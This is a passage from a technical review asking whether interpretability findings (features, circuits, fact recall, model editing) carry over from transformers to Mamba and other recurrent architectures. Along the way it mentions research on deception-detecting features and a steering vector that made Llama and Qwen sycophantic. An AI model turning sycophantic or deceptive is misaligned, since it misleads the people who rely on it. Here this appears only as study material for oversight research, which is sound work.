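The dot product of this state with the query is again 22. A researcher can therefore use both kinds of tools, reading the weights 1 and 0.6 like an attention pattern or intervening on the state (22, 16). The weights should be interpreted carefully because they don't have to sum to 1 and can be negative.

The difference from ordinary attention appears when the output should depend only on the first token. If the query vector were ten times as long, the scores would be 10 and 6. Softmax would turn these into weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, giving an output of about 10.2, close to the first token's value. In linear attention, the longer query multiplies the whole output by ten, giving 220, and the two tokens remain mixed in the same proportions. So even though the layer can be written as attention, findings about softmax attention may not apply to it.

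The most useful approach is to describe the layers and test them. Arora and colleagues tested two designs with linear attention. Based, which alternates linear attention with short convolutions, showed the same pattern as the transformer, while DeltaNet, which updates its state by a different rule, showed the same pattern as Mamba. Both results could not have been predicted from the label "attention" or the label "recurrent".

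### A fair test of architecture

Ideally, researchers would test transfer by training two models that differ only in architecture. Wang and colleagues came fairly close with Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a training dataset and a tokenizer. Pythia has 30 million more parameters because it uses separate matrices for reading tokens in and predicting them. The comparison by Nagaraj and colleagues lacked several of the controls that such a test needs.

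When models are trained on different data, researchers can't tell whether a finding failed to transfer because of the architecture. If Mamba had no feature for legal citations, for example, it might have been trained on few legal documents. The mismatch is less of a problem when a finding does transfer, because holding across a change in both data and architecture is a harder test.

A shared tokenizer is important because researchers usually compare activations token by token. If one model's tokenizer keeps "Jordan" as a single token and the other's splits it into "Jor" and "dan", the activations don't match one to one, and a mechanism that copies one token in the first model has to copy two in the second. In both studies, the two models shared a tokenizer and were run on the same text.

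Model size can affect results even when the architecture stays the same. In Trott's experiment, larger Pythia models developed previous-token heads earlier and gave more attention to the previous token at their peak. A large difference in size could produce similar gaps between a transformer and Mamba. Nagaraj and colleagues compared a 6-layer Pythia of 70 million parameters with a 24-layer Mamba of 130 million, so architecture isn't the only possible explanation for the differences they found.

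Parameter count doesn't fully measure a model's size. The state-space models in *Retrievit* improved with a larger state but remained worse than the transformer. Training settings can matter too, so Arora and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each architecture. They also varied the width, and Mamba's probability of a correct answer rose from 6.5% at the smallest width to 90.3% at the largest. A comparison at only one width could easily have made Mamba look incapable of the task.

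Comparisons between architectures should also use matching interpretability tools. Nagaraj and colleagues used a dictionary of 12,288 features for Mamba and one of 32,768 for Pythia. They found a Mamba feature that responded to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to timestamps. They suggested that Mamba's fixed-size state might force it to combine unrelated things, but acknowledged that a smaller dictionary could have the same effect. They examined only this one pair in detail.

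A seed baseline is the similarity between two models of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. Without it, researchers could attribute ordinary variation between training runs to the architecture. Suppose features in a transformer and a Mamba have an average correlation of 0.70 with their closest matches. The change of architecture accounts for very little of the difference if two transformers reach 0.72, but for a lot if they reach 0.95. Wang and colleagues measured this baseline with a second Pythia and found that features matched almost as well across architectures as across seeds. They also trained a second set of sparse autoencoders on the first Pythia to see how much of the variation came from the autoencoders.

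The most serious omission in the study by Nagaraj and colleagues is a chance baseline, meaning the score that unrelated features or models would get. They scored each pair of Mamba and Pythia features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. For each Mamba feature, they kept the best score among all 32,768 Pythia features. These best scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and the researchers counted every feature above 0.35 as aligned. Even the two features in the closest pair were active together on only 41% of the tokens where either was active.

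Unrelated features could reach such scores. A Pythia feature active on every token would score 0.40 with any Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens, whatever the two represented. Nagaraj and colleagues didn't report whether this happened, and they recommended that later studies compare random pairs of features. Until someone does, the 99.98% figure reflects where they set the threshold and is very weak evidence that the architectures learn the same features.

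Finally, a fair test needs a causal check, because two models can contain the same information without using it in the same way. Bosco and Srinivasan could tell from one component of a Mamba model whether a prompt was harmful, but holding that component constant didn't change the model's refusals. To show that two models share a mechanism, researchers have to change the corresponding activations in both and get the predicted change in behaviour. They should also compare the result with that of a random change of the same size, since a large enough change in any direction can alter a model's behaviour.

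## Whether different architectures learn the same features

A transformer and a Mamba model of similar size, trained on the same text, seem to learn largely the same features. In the most careful comparison so far, changing the architecture made the features only slightly less similar than changing the random seed did. But the evidence is much stronger for simple features, such as those that respond to a single word, than for the abstract ones that alignment researchers most want to find.

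### Universality in image networks

Before the transformer existed, researchers were already asking whether separately trained networks learn the same features. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers recorded how strongly each neuron responded to the validation images, then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated most with its own.

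Some neurons had counterparts with correlations close to 1, while the worst matches reached only about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features but that each also learns some rare ones of its own. They also suggested that some matches were poor because each neuron could have only one partner. If one network uses six neurons for human faces and another uses five, the sixth neuron is left without a partner even though both networks represent faces. Sparse autoencoders can cause a similar problem, because two dictionaries may divide one concept into different numbers of features.

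*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states the idea as a general hypothesis called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." One of its main examples is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. It reports curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. But all four are convolutional networks, so they differ less from each other than a transformer does from Mamba.

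Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal" because they had compared only a few low-level features. They also warned that two features can be highly correlated and still be different. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, but a picture of a cat could activate only the fur detector. They thought a better test would be to work out what several features do and then show that the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights, form in many networks.

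The answer affects what researchers should study. Olah and colleagues argued that if universality is true in a strong form, researchers can compile a catalogue of features that applies to many models, like a periodic table. If it is mostly false, they argued, researchers have to focus on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

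In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world, which correspond here to the images and text.

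Two of the arguments in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" could apply to any architecture. First, fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that a model could learn. Second, a larger model can represent more functions, so two large models are more likely than two small ones to reach the same best solution. The second argument assumes that both models can represent that solution, which isn't guaranteed when one of them has a fixed-size state.

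Huh and colleagues compared models that have different coordinates by looking at which inputs each model represents as similar. Suppose a vision model processes a thousand photographs and a language model processes their captions. For a photograph of a harbour, the researchers list the ten photographs nearest to it in the vision model, then the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. If four of the listed photographs have their captions on the second list, the harbour's score is 0.4. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. It needs no mapping between the two models because it uses only distances within each one.

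Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. They also found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The 78 models differed in architecture, training objective and data all at once, so the result shows that similar representations can form despite these differences, but not how much architecture affects the similarity.

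*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. One problem is that centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, gives positive scores even to unrelated activations, and these scores rise with the width of the vectors. For random noise with d entries per vector and n inputs, the linear version gives roughly d/(n + d), or 0.5 when d equals n. Larger models usually have wider vectors, so they can look more alike even when their representations are no more similar.

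The other problem is that deeper models can get higher scores by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model give 288 pairs, and the highest of 288 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 20.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right photographs, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the highest score. Many shuffles give a distribution of scores for unrelated inputs. If τ is the score that only 5% of the distribution exceeds, the calibrated score is

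s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.50, and 0.56 if τ is 0.10.

Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction reduced the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the capability of its language model from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that capable models converge on which inputs are close neighbours but not on the distances between them.

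*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the agreement isn't only local. It connected all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every input with the smallest total distance, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap remained after the same calibration and generally rose with model capacity. But the tree is partly a local measure, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

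You and colleagues also found that agreement weakened as they required distances to match more closely, for both neighbours and trees. Their stricter settings are very demanding. In the middle one, a 1% difference in a distance removes nearly two thirds of the credit for a shared link, so a drop in scores is unsurprising. Both groups still agree that models converge more on which items are near each other than on exact geometry. This limits what a simple mapping between models can achieve. A rotation preserves every distance, so if the distances in two models differ, no rotation can map one exactly onto the other.

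*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the hypothesis on philosophical grounds, arguing that similar internal structures don't show that two models represent the same reality unless there is a criterion for what those structures are about. The detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies are a simple example.

This debate provides only indirect evidence about whether different architectures learn the same features. The language models that Gröger and colleagues tested (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) are all transformers. Even if Mamba and a transformer had a perfect nearest-neighbour score, researchers would still have to compare individual features to find out whether Mamba has a particular feature that the transformer has.

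### Features in Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, the closely matched pair described earlier. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every block, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, and ran both models on the same million tokens of web text. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature i, they then found the most highly correlated Mamba feature:

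ρᵢ = maxⱼ E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the strengths of Pythia feature i and Mamba feature j on the same token, and μ, σ and E are the averages, standard deviations and expectation over the million tokens. A value of 1 means the two features rise and fall together exactly. The two autoencoders share no data except the text, so nothing in their training pushes the features to match.

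The table sets the result beside the two baselines described earlier, from retrained autoencoders and from a second Pythia.

| Pythia compared with | What differs | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| the same Pythia | autoencoder training | 0.81 |
| a second Pythia | autoencoder training, random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | autoencoder training, random seed, architecture | 0.74 |

The first row shows that much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders themselves, since two sets trained on the same activations reach an average of only 0.81. A new random seed lowers the average by a further 0.05, and a new architecture lowers it by another 0.02.

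More than 30% of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a score above 0.95. Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. The remaining 10% amounts to nearly 29,500 features, so many individual features could depend on the architecture even if the average difference is small. Some of those differences will be noise from the autoencoders.

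The matches also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, a recurrent model of 169 million parameters, the results were similar though slightly lower. They attributed the difference to autoencoder training or unknown factors and didn't conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is.

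The 0.02 difference may be imprecise, partly because it comes from one Mamba and one alternative seed, and another seed might have given a slightly different baseline. The search also favoured Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so had 589,824 candidates for each Pythia feature, against 294,912 in the second Pythia. Searching only every other Mamba layer could only have lowered the average or left it unchanged.

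The result also covers only the features that the autoencoders found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare features the autoencoders missed could differ more between architectures, and that an autoencoder may combine several real features into one. Still, the result is good evidence that most of the features researchers can currently extract from a small transformer also exist in a small Mamba.

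### Simple features match better than complex ones

Wang and colleagues noticed that feature pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple ones that responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Pairs for more complex ideas mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features that scored below about 0.2 usually had no recognisable meaning.

To check this pattern, they gave GPT-4o the ten passages that most activated each feature and asked it to rate the feature's complexity from 1 to 5. A feature for an opening bracket would get a 1, one for website addresses a 3, and one for "feelings of togetherness" a 5. Simpler features had better matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia. Very few features received a 5.

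A match between simple features is weak evidence of what a model has learned to compute. The residual stream contains the token's vector from the start, so two models with the same tokenizer could both have a feature for "(" even if their layers worked quite differently. Such features also raise the average, because the autoencoders for several layers can each find the same one.

Safety researchers look for more abstract features. A feature for deception would have to respond both to a lie about a bank balance and to a false excuse for missing a meeting, even if the two passages share hardly any words. Models as small as Pythia-160M may not have a clear deception feature, and Wang and colleagues didn't look for one. Their results suggest only that such a feature would probably have a weaker match in another architecture than a feature for brackets would.

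How much a weaker match matters depends on why it is weaker. Suppose two features each activate on 1,000 of the million tokens, always with the same strength. A correlation of 0.5 then means that they share about 500 tokens. If a researcher found a deception feature in the transformer and relied on its match in Mamba, the match would not activate on about half of the tokens that activated the original. But two features can also have a correlation of 0.5 if they activate on the same tokens with different strengths, and then the match might detect deception just as well. Wang and colleagues lean towards this second explanation for features with a common theme. A direct test would be to run both models on labelled examples of honest and deceptive text and compare the AUROC of the two features.

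The architecture doesn't seem to be the main reason complex features match poorly, since they also match poorly between two Pythia models trained with different random seeds. A safety team that relied on a particular feature would have to find it again in its next transformer as well as in a Mamba model.

### The claim that 99.98% of features align

Nagaraj and colleagues reported 99.98% alignment, which seems to show much stronger agreement. They used 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text, ten times as many as Wang and colleagues, but took activations from only one layer in the middle of each model. They also ignored how strongly a feature responded, counting it as active on a token if its strength was above zero.

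The overlap score described earlier, the Jaccard similarity J, is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. A pair counted as aligned if its score was above 0.35. If each feature is active on 1,000 tokens and they share 519, the score is 519/1,481, or just over 0.35. So a pair could count as aligned even though each feature was inactive on nearly half of the tokens that activated the other.

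Nagaraj and colleagues chose this threshold after seeing the scores, and they acknowledge that it isn't an absolute standard. The highest score was 0.411, so a threshold of 0.42 would have produced no aligned features.

Whether a score of 0.35 is impressive depends on how often the features are active. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction q of tokens, at random, they are both active on q² of the tokens and at least one is active on 2q − q². The expected score is therefore

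J = q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

If two features are each active on 1% of tokens, the score expected by chance is about 0.005, so a score of 0.35 would be strong evidence that they are related. If both are active on about 52% of tokens, the score expected by chance is already 0.35.

Frequent activity may have affected these results, although a feature active on half of all tokens would be unusual, because sparse autoencoders are designed to keep most features at zero. Counting every strength above zero includes activations too weak to mean much. The search for each best match would also favour any Pythia feature active on nearly every token, since such a feature can score well with unrelated features, as noted earlier. If Mamba features were matched with Pythia features of this kind, those active on 23% to 41% of tokens would produce the whole observed range.

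It is also strange that no score exceeds 0.411 if the two models have nearly the same features. Features for a single token should be active on almost the same tokens in both models and score close to 1, and Wang and colleagues found many correlations above 0.95 for such features. If a few dense Pythia features were the best match for thousands of Mamba features, that would explain both the low maximum and the narrow range of scores.

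The researchers could use their existing data to test whether the reported alignment is due to chance. They could report how often each feature is active and how many different Pythia features appear among the best matches. They could also adapt the method of Gröger and colleagues by pairing Mamba's activations on each text with Pythia's activations on a different text, then repeating the search over all 32,768 features. They would need to move whole texts of 1,024 tokens, because the activations of neighbouring tokens are related. Best scores around 0.35 on the mismatched texts would mean the reported alignment is mostly chance, while scores around 0.01 would mean it is real, although the typical match would still be partial.

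The paper's explanation for the exceptions has a similar weakness. Only three Mamba features fell below the 0.35 threshold. One responded most strongly to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles and another to the slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba needs such features to reset its state at document boundaries because, unlike a transformer, it can't access earlier text directly. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't intervene on the features to see whether the state changed. Pythia might have similar features in one of the five layers they didn't examine.

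For now, Wang and colleagues provide the better evidence. Their estimate of similarity is lower, but they also used the same method to compare two transformers, which gives a baseline.

### Features that only one model has

The comparisons so far start with separate dictionaries and look for matches. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It takes both models' activations for the same text, computes a single list of feature strengths fᵢ and reconstructs each model's activation with its own set of directions:

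x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ
x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

If dᵢᴮ is zero, feature i contributes nothing to the reconstruction of model B's activations, and researchers treat it as exclusive to model A. An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss such features because each one reduces the reconstruction error for only one model, while a shared feature reduces it for both.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the crosscoder's design to make exclusive features easier to find. They divided the dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one shared, and fixed the other model's directions at zero in each exclusive part. On artificial data where the exclusive concepts were known, the new version found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also generally produced more false positives.

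They then applied it to the middle layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of the features exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced text resembling propaganda when the researchers added the feature's direction, and answered more truthfully when they subtracted it. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism.

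To check that these features were exclusive to one model, the researchers used a method that doesn't involve the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and applied it to each feature's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the other with the mapped one, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. Both political features got the highest possible exclusivity score, meaning that steering with the mapped direction didn't reproduce the effect in the other model.

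When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder with three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. Most of the features labelled exclusive didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to find candidates that need further tests.

They used the shared part of the dictionary to test whether a steering vector could be moved from one model to the other. They took a vector that made Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it and combined the corresponding Qwen directions. Adding the result to Qwen made it sycophantic in much the same way. Llama and Qwen therefore have enough in common for at least one safety-relevant direction to transfer between them.

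Despite its title, the paper provides little evidence about architecture, because Llama and Qwen have nearly the same one. Their training data and fine-tuning are much more likely sources of a feature for Chinese or American politics than any detail of the attention layers. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features come from.

They also compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Only the first is a mixture-of-experts model, so this pair does differ in architecture, but it also differs in size, maker, data and safety training. They unexpectedly found that the OpenAI model had an exclusive feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The DeepSeek model again had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen model, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

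A feature can be exclusive to one model even if the other model understands the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may understand what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is. They claim only that Llama has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's and has the same effect on Llama's answers.

The number of exclusive features can't measure how different two models are, because the researchers decide in advance how much of the dictionary to reserve for them. Even a crosscoder trained on two seeds of the same model would have this reserved space, and training would probably fill it with features. Crosscoders need only activations, so researchers could train one on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M and another on two seeds of Pythia, then compare how many exclusive features pass the steering test in each. If more pass for the first pair, that would be evidence that some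 features depend on the architecture.

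## Whether different architectures compute in the same way

Two models can contain the same feature and compute it in different ways. If a model has a feature for "Mary" active at the end of "John gave a drink to", a researcher knows that the model has found the answer but not how. To compare the computations, researchers must compare circuits, which they have done for transformers and Mamba on a few simple tasks. The two architectures seem to take similar steps on these tasks, but they carry them out in different components and often at different positions in the text.

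### One algorithm with many versions

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. They chose tasks this simple so that they could work out the whole algorithm the networks learned.

The networks learned to treat each element as a rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a rotation of 270 degrees and 5 is a rotation of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

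score(c) = 2 cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

The score is highest when the angle for c equals the sum of the other two angles. Other groups, such as the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects, need larger matrices in place of rotations. A representation of a group is a set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's elements combine.

Most groups have several representations, and a network can use any that distinguishes the answers. On the clock, treating each hour as a turn of either 30 degrees or 150 degrees would give the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues trained plain MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and found the same algorithm in every network, but the networks differed in which representations they learned. Among 50 MLPs trained on the reordering task, most learned two representations, typically the same two, while others learned different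 ones or more than two. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the MLPs, although they had more parameters.

The researchers also found strong evidence for the algorithm by removing parts of the network's computation. In the network they studied most closely, removing the main product of matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Removing the parts that the algorithm doesn't use left performance intact or improved it.

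Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because the networks learn solutions from a common family but differ in which ones they learn. Under strong universality, they would all have learned the same circuits. If language models behave like these small networks, researchers can use a circuit found in one model as a guide to what to look for in another, but they still have to check whether it is there. Comparisons of circuits would then need a baseline from models that differ only in their random seed, as comparisons of features do. The experiment is only a limited test of architecture, because both kinds of network did the multiplication in an MLP layer, which Mamba doesn't have.

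### Completing a repeated phrase

Induction, the completion of a repeated phrase, is the best-understood computation in small transformers. When "Harry" reappears in a text that contains "Harry Potter", the two attention heads described earlier link "Harry" to "Potter" and copy "Potter" into the prediction.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for the same computation in Mamba-130M. In ordinary activation patching, a replaced value can affect everything computed after it. Path patching lets the change travel only along chosen routes and holds the other routes at their original values. The researchers used random sequences of the form A B … A and measured how much each replacement lowered the logit of B, its score before the softmax. A drop of 10 divides the odds of B by about 22,000 if the other scores stay the same.

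They worked backwards from the prediction. First they took the state just before the second A and replaced it, one layer at a time, with the state from a sequence where another token followed the first A. The replacement had a large effect only at layer 17 of the 24. They then searched for the position where the information entered that layer's state, and for the tokens it came from.

| Value replaced | Where it had a large effect | Change in the logit of B |
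|---|---|---|
| State before the second A | layer 17 | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Input to the state in layer 17 | the token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the convolution, with B changed | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to the convolution, with A changed | the first A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The ranges cover distances of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, lowering the logit by 0.7 to 2.0. Layer 12 also lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances, so layer 17 may not account for the whole effect when the phrases are far apart.

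In the example, Mamba's convolution combines "Harry" and "Potter" at the token "went", where layer 17 writes the pair into its state. The model reads the pair when "Harry" appears again. Wang and colleagues call the one-token delay in writing the pair "off by one". The convolution also covers the current token, so Mamba could have written the pair at "Potter", and they don't know why the delay occurs.

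They conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, in which the model attaches a token to the one before it, stores the pair and looks it up later. But they acknowledge that they didn't measure how similar the circuits are. The task almost guarantees some agreement at this level of description, since any model that completes "Harry" with "Potter" has to associate the two words and retrieve the association. It is more informative that Mamba has a compact circuit at all, concentrated mostly in one layer. A researcher who knows the transformer circuit would know which steps to look for in Mamba, but would look at the wrong position if they expected Mamba to store the pair at "Potter".

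### Finding the indirect object

Indirect object identification requires more steps, so two models can differ in more ways. The GPT-2 circuit described earlier finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes other heads in this circuit that counteract the copying by lowering the correct name's score. GPT-2 small answers roughly 80% of prompts for this task correctly, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

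Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Their prompts had three names, as in "Then Anna, Ben and Carla went to the park. Carla and Anna gave a ball to", where the answer is "Ben". The model got about 96% right. This accuracy isn't directly comparable to GPT-2's, because prompts for GPT-2 usually have two names.

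Three experiments suggested that layer 39 is important. When the researchers replaced each layer's input with its value from a prompt that had a different answer, the output changed most for layers 0 and 39. Deleting the output of either layer was also especially damaging, although the researchers could delete about half of the layers, chosen one at a time, with little loss of accuracy. They found that GPT-2 small tolerates the removal of layers similarly.

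In the third experiment, they stopped all layers from moving relevant information between tokens. They then unblocked layers one by one, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was the first choice every time. Layer 15 also appeared in every final set, but layer 0 appeared in only 18% of them. Layer 0 therefore matters mainly for what it does within each position.

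Layer 39's convolution also shifts each name forward one position, so "Ben" in the example enters the state at "and". Wang and colleagues found the same shift on this task in Mamba-130M. Two separate groups have thus found this pattern, in two Mamba models and on two tasks.

To find out how the state stores names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the vectors that enter it, separately for each name at each position in the prompt where a name can occur. They then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another. The model scored the new name higher than the original more than 95% of the time. The state therefore stores names as approximately linear directions that researchers can swap, much as they do with steering vectors.

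The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in a prompt, but they worked much less well when swapped between a name's first and second mention. So Mamba represents a name such as "Anna" differently when it is repeated. The convolution in layer 39 can't produce this difference, because it covers only the current token and the two before it. (It has a fourth slot, but in this model the slot's effect is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.) An earlier layer must have moved the information that the name is a repeat.

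Both models therefore distinguish repeated names from new ones and bring the answer to the last token. Mamba's layer 39 writes the relevant information almost entirely to that token. When the researchers cut the layer's connections to all other positions in a smaller circuit they had extracted, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%. But they didn't work out which layers mark the repetition, or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a name. It is also unknown whether Mamba suppresses the repeated name, as GPT-2 does. The study explains one step of Mamba's circuit well, but it doesn't establish that the whole circuit matches the transformer's.

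Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had more success transferring the methods. They used two automatic tools developed for transformers to find which connections between layers a task depends on in Mamba. After pruning, the model answered 88% of new prompts correctly using only the remaining connections. The tools don't identify what information each connection carries, so a researcher still has to work that out by hand, as in a transformer.

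### Recalling a fact

The answers to the last two tasks are in the prompt, but to complete "Michael Jordan professionally played", a model has to get the answer from its weights. Sen Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to compare how Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b recall 400 facts of six kinds, such as the capitals of countries and the headquarters of companies.

Earlier research on GPT models found two sites where patching restores the correct answer. The early site is the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers. The late site is the last token of the prompt ("played") in the later layers. Mamba has both sites. Up to about layer 46 of 64, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the subject's last token and little elsewhere. After that layer, the effect at the prompt's last token jumped to nearly 100%. This shift was sharper in Mamba than in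 Pythia.

The components at the two sites correspond less well. The table gives the effect of restoring each component's output.

| Component | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer MLP | strong | weak |
| Transformer attention | weak | strong |
| Mamba state-space layer | weak | strong |
| Mamba gate | weak | very weak |
| Whole Mamba block | strong | strong |

Mamba's state-space layer behaves like attention, but no single component behaves like the MLP. The gate comes closest, though its effect is small. When Sen Sharma and colleagues then blocked different components, the output projection, the matrix that turns the gated readout back into a residual-stream vector, carried the most effect at both sites. In a transformer, a researcher can look for stored facts in the MLPs and for their retrieval in attention, but Mamba mixes these roles within one block.

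#### Editing a fact

The researchers also tried to change facts in Mamba with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues developed for transformers. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. To make the model place Emmanuel Macron in charge of England, the researcher finds the key k that the matrix receives at the end of "Emmanuel Macron", and a value v that leads the model to answer "England". The simplest update that connects the two is

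W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The added matrix has rank one, so it changes the output along only one direction. Suppose k is (1, 0), W turns it into (2, 0), and the desired value is (5, 1). The update adds (3, 1) to the output for k and nothing to the output for (0, 1), which is at right angles to k. Real keys are not all at right angles to each other, so an edit can affect other facts. ROME is designed to keep these side effects small.

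In a transformer, ROME edits the second matrix of an MLP. Mamba has no such matrix, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of its three large projections: the one into the convolution, the one into the gate, and the output projection. They tested the edits on 2,000 examples, checking whether the model preferred the new answer, whether it still did when they reworded the prompt, and whether related facts stayed the same. All three projections gave high scores over a range of early and middle layers. The output projection worked best overall, but its scores fell after about layer 43, close to where the early site ends.

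The successful edits are good evidence that the method transfers, but weaker evidence about where Mamba stores facts. Peter Hase and colleagues had already found that the layers where patching has the largest effect in transformers aren't necessarily the best ones to edit. Another reason for caution is that edits through Mamba's gate failed at some middle layers, even though they worked well at neighbouring ones.

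Another comparison gave nearly the same result for both architectures. The researchers tested whether a single linear map could replace the model's computation for a whole relation, for example by turning the vector for any country into one for its capital. Maps estimated from five examples each recovered more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, the maps did poorly on relations with many possible answers.

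Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that these similarities come from reading text in order. A model can't identify the subject before the end of "Michael Jordan", and retrieving facts about him at "Jordan" makes them available for predicting the words that follow. This applies to any model that reads from left to right, whatever its layers are. If they are right, the early site should also appear in new recurrent models and hybrids. Two models are too few to confirm the explanation, but other researchers can test this prediction.

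#### A reported difference in how facts are stored

A later comparison by Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, seems to contradict this. They disrupted selected parts of the activations in Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small and measured perplexity on factual prompts. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the correct answer more probability. On prompts about capital cities, the disruption raised perplexity from 40 to 231 in Mamba but lowered it from 121 to 79 in GPT-2. They concluded that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping parts of its activations.

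The reported 394.1% increase in Mamba's perplexity matches only one of the nine relations tested, the original network of a television programme. The average increase across all nine is about 198%, with a range of 46% to 475%. This is still a large effect, whereas GPT-2's perplexity fell for seven of the nine relations.

But the comparison isn't well controlled. The researchers selected Mamba's subspaces by how strongly they vary with its step size, which GPT-2 doesn't have. For steering, they selected 668 of 768 subspaces. If the factual test disrupted a similar share, a large loss of knowledge would be expected and wouldn't show that Mamba stores facts in a few places. The two models' training data also differed. Sen Sharma and colleagues used a better-matched pair and tested both models on the same 400 facts, so their results are better evidence.

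### Reading Mamba as attention

Researchers can also compare the architectures by rewriting one in terms of the other. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this for the original Mamba. Writing out its recurrence in full gives implicit attention weights, like the one shown earlier for Mamba-2. With an empty state at the start, the first three states of a channel are

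h₁ = b₁x₁
h₂ = a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂
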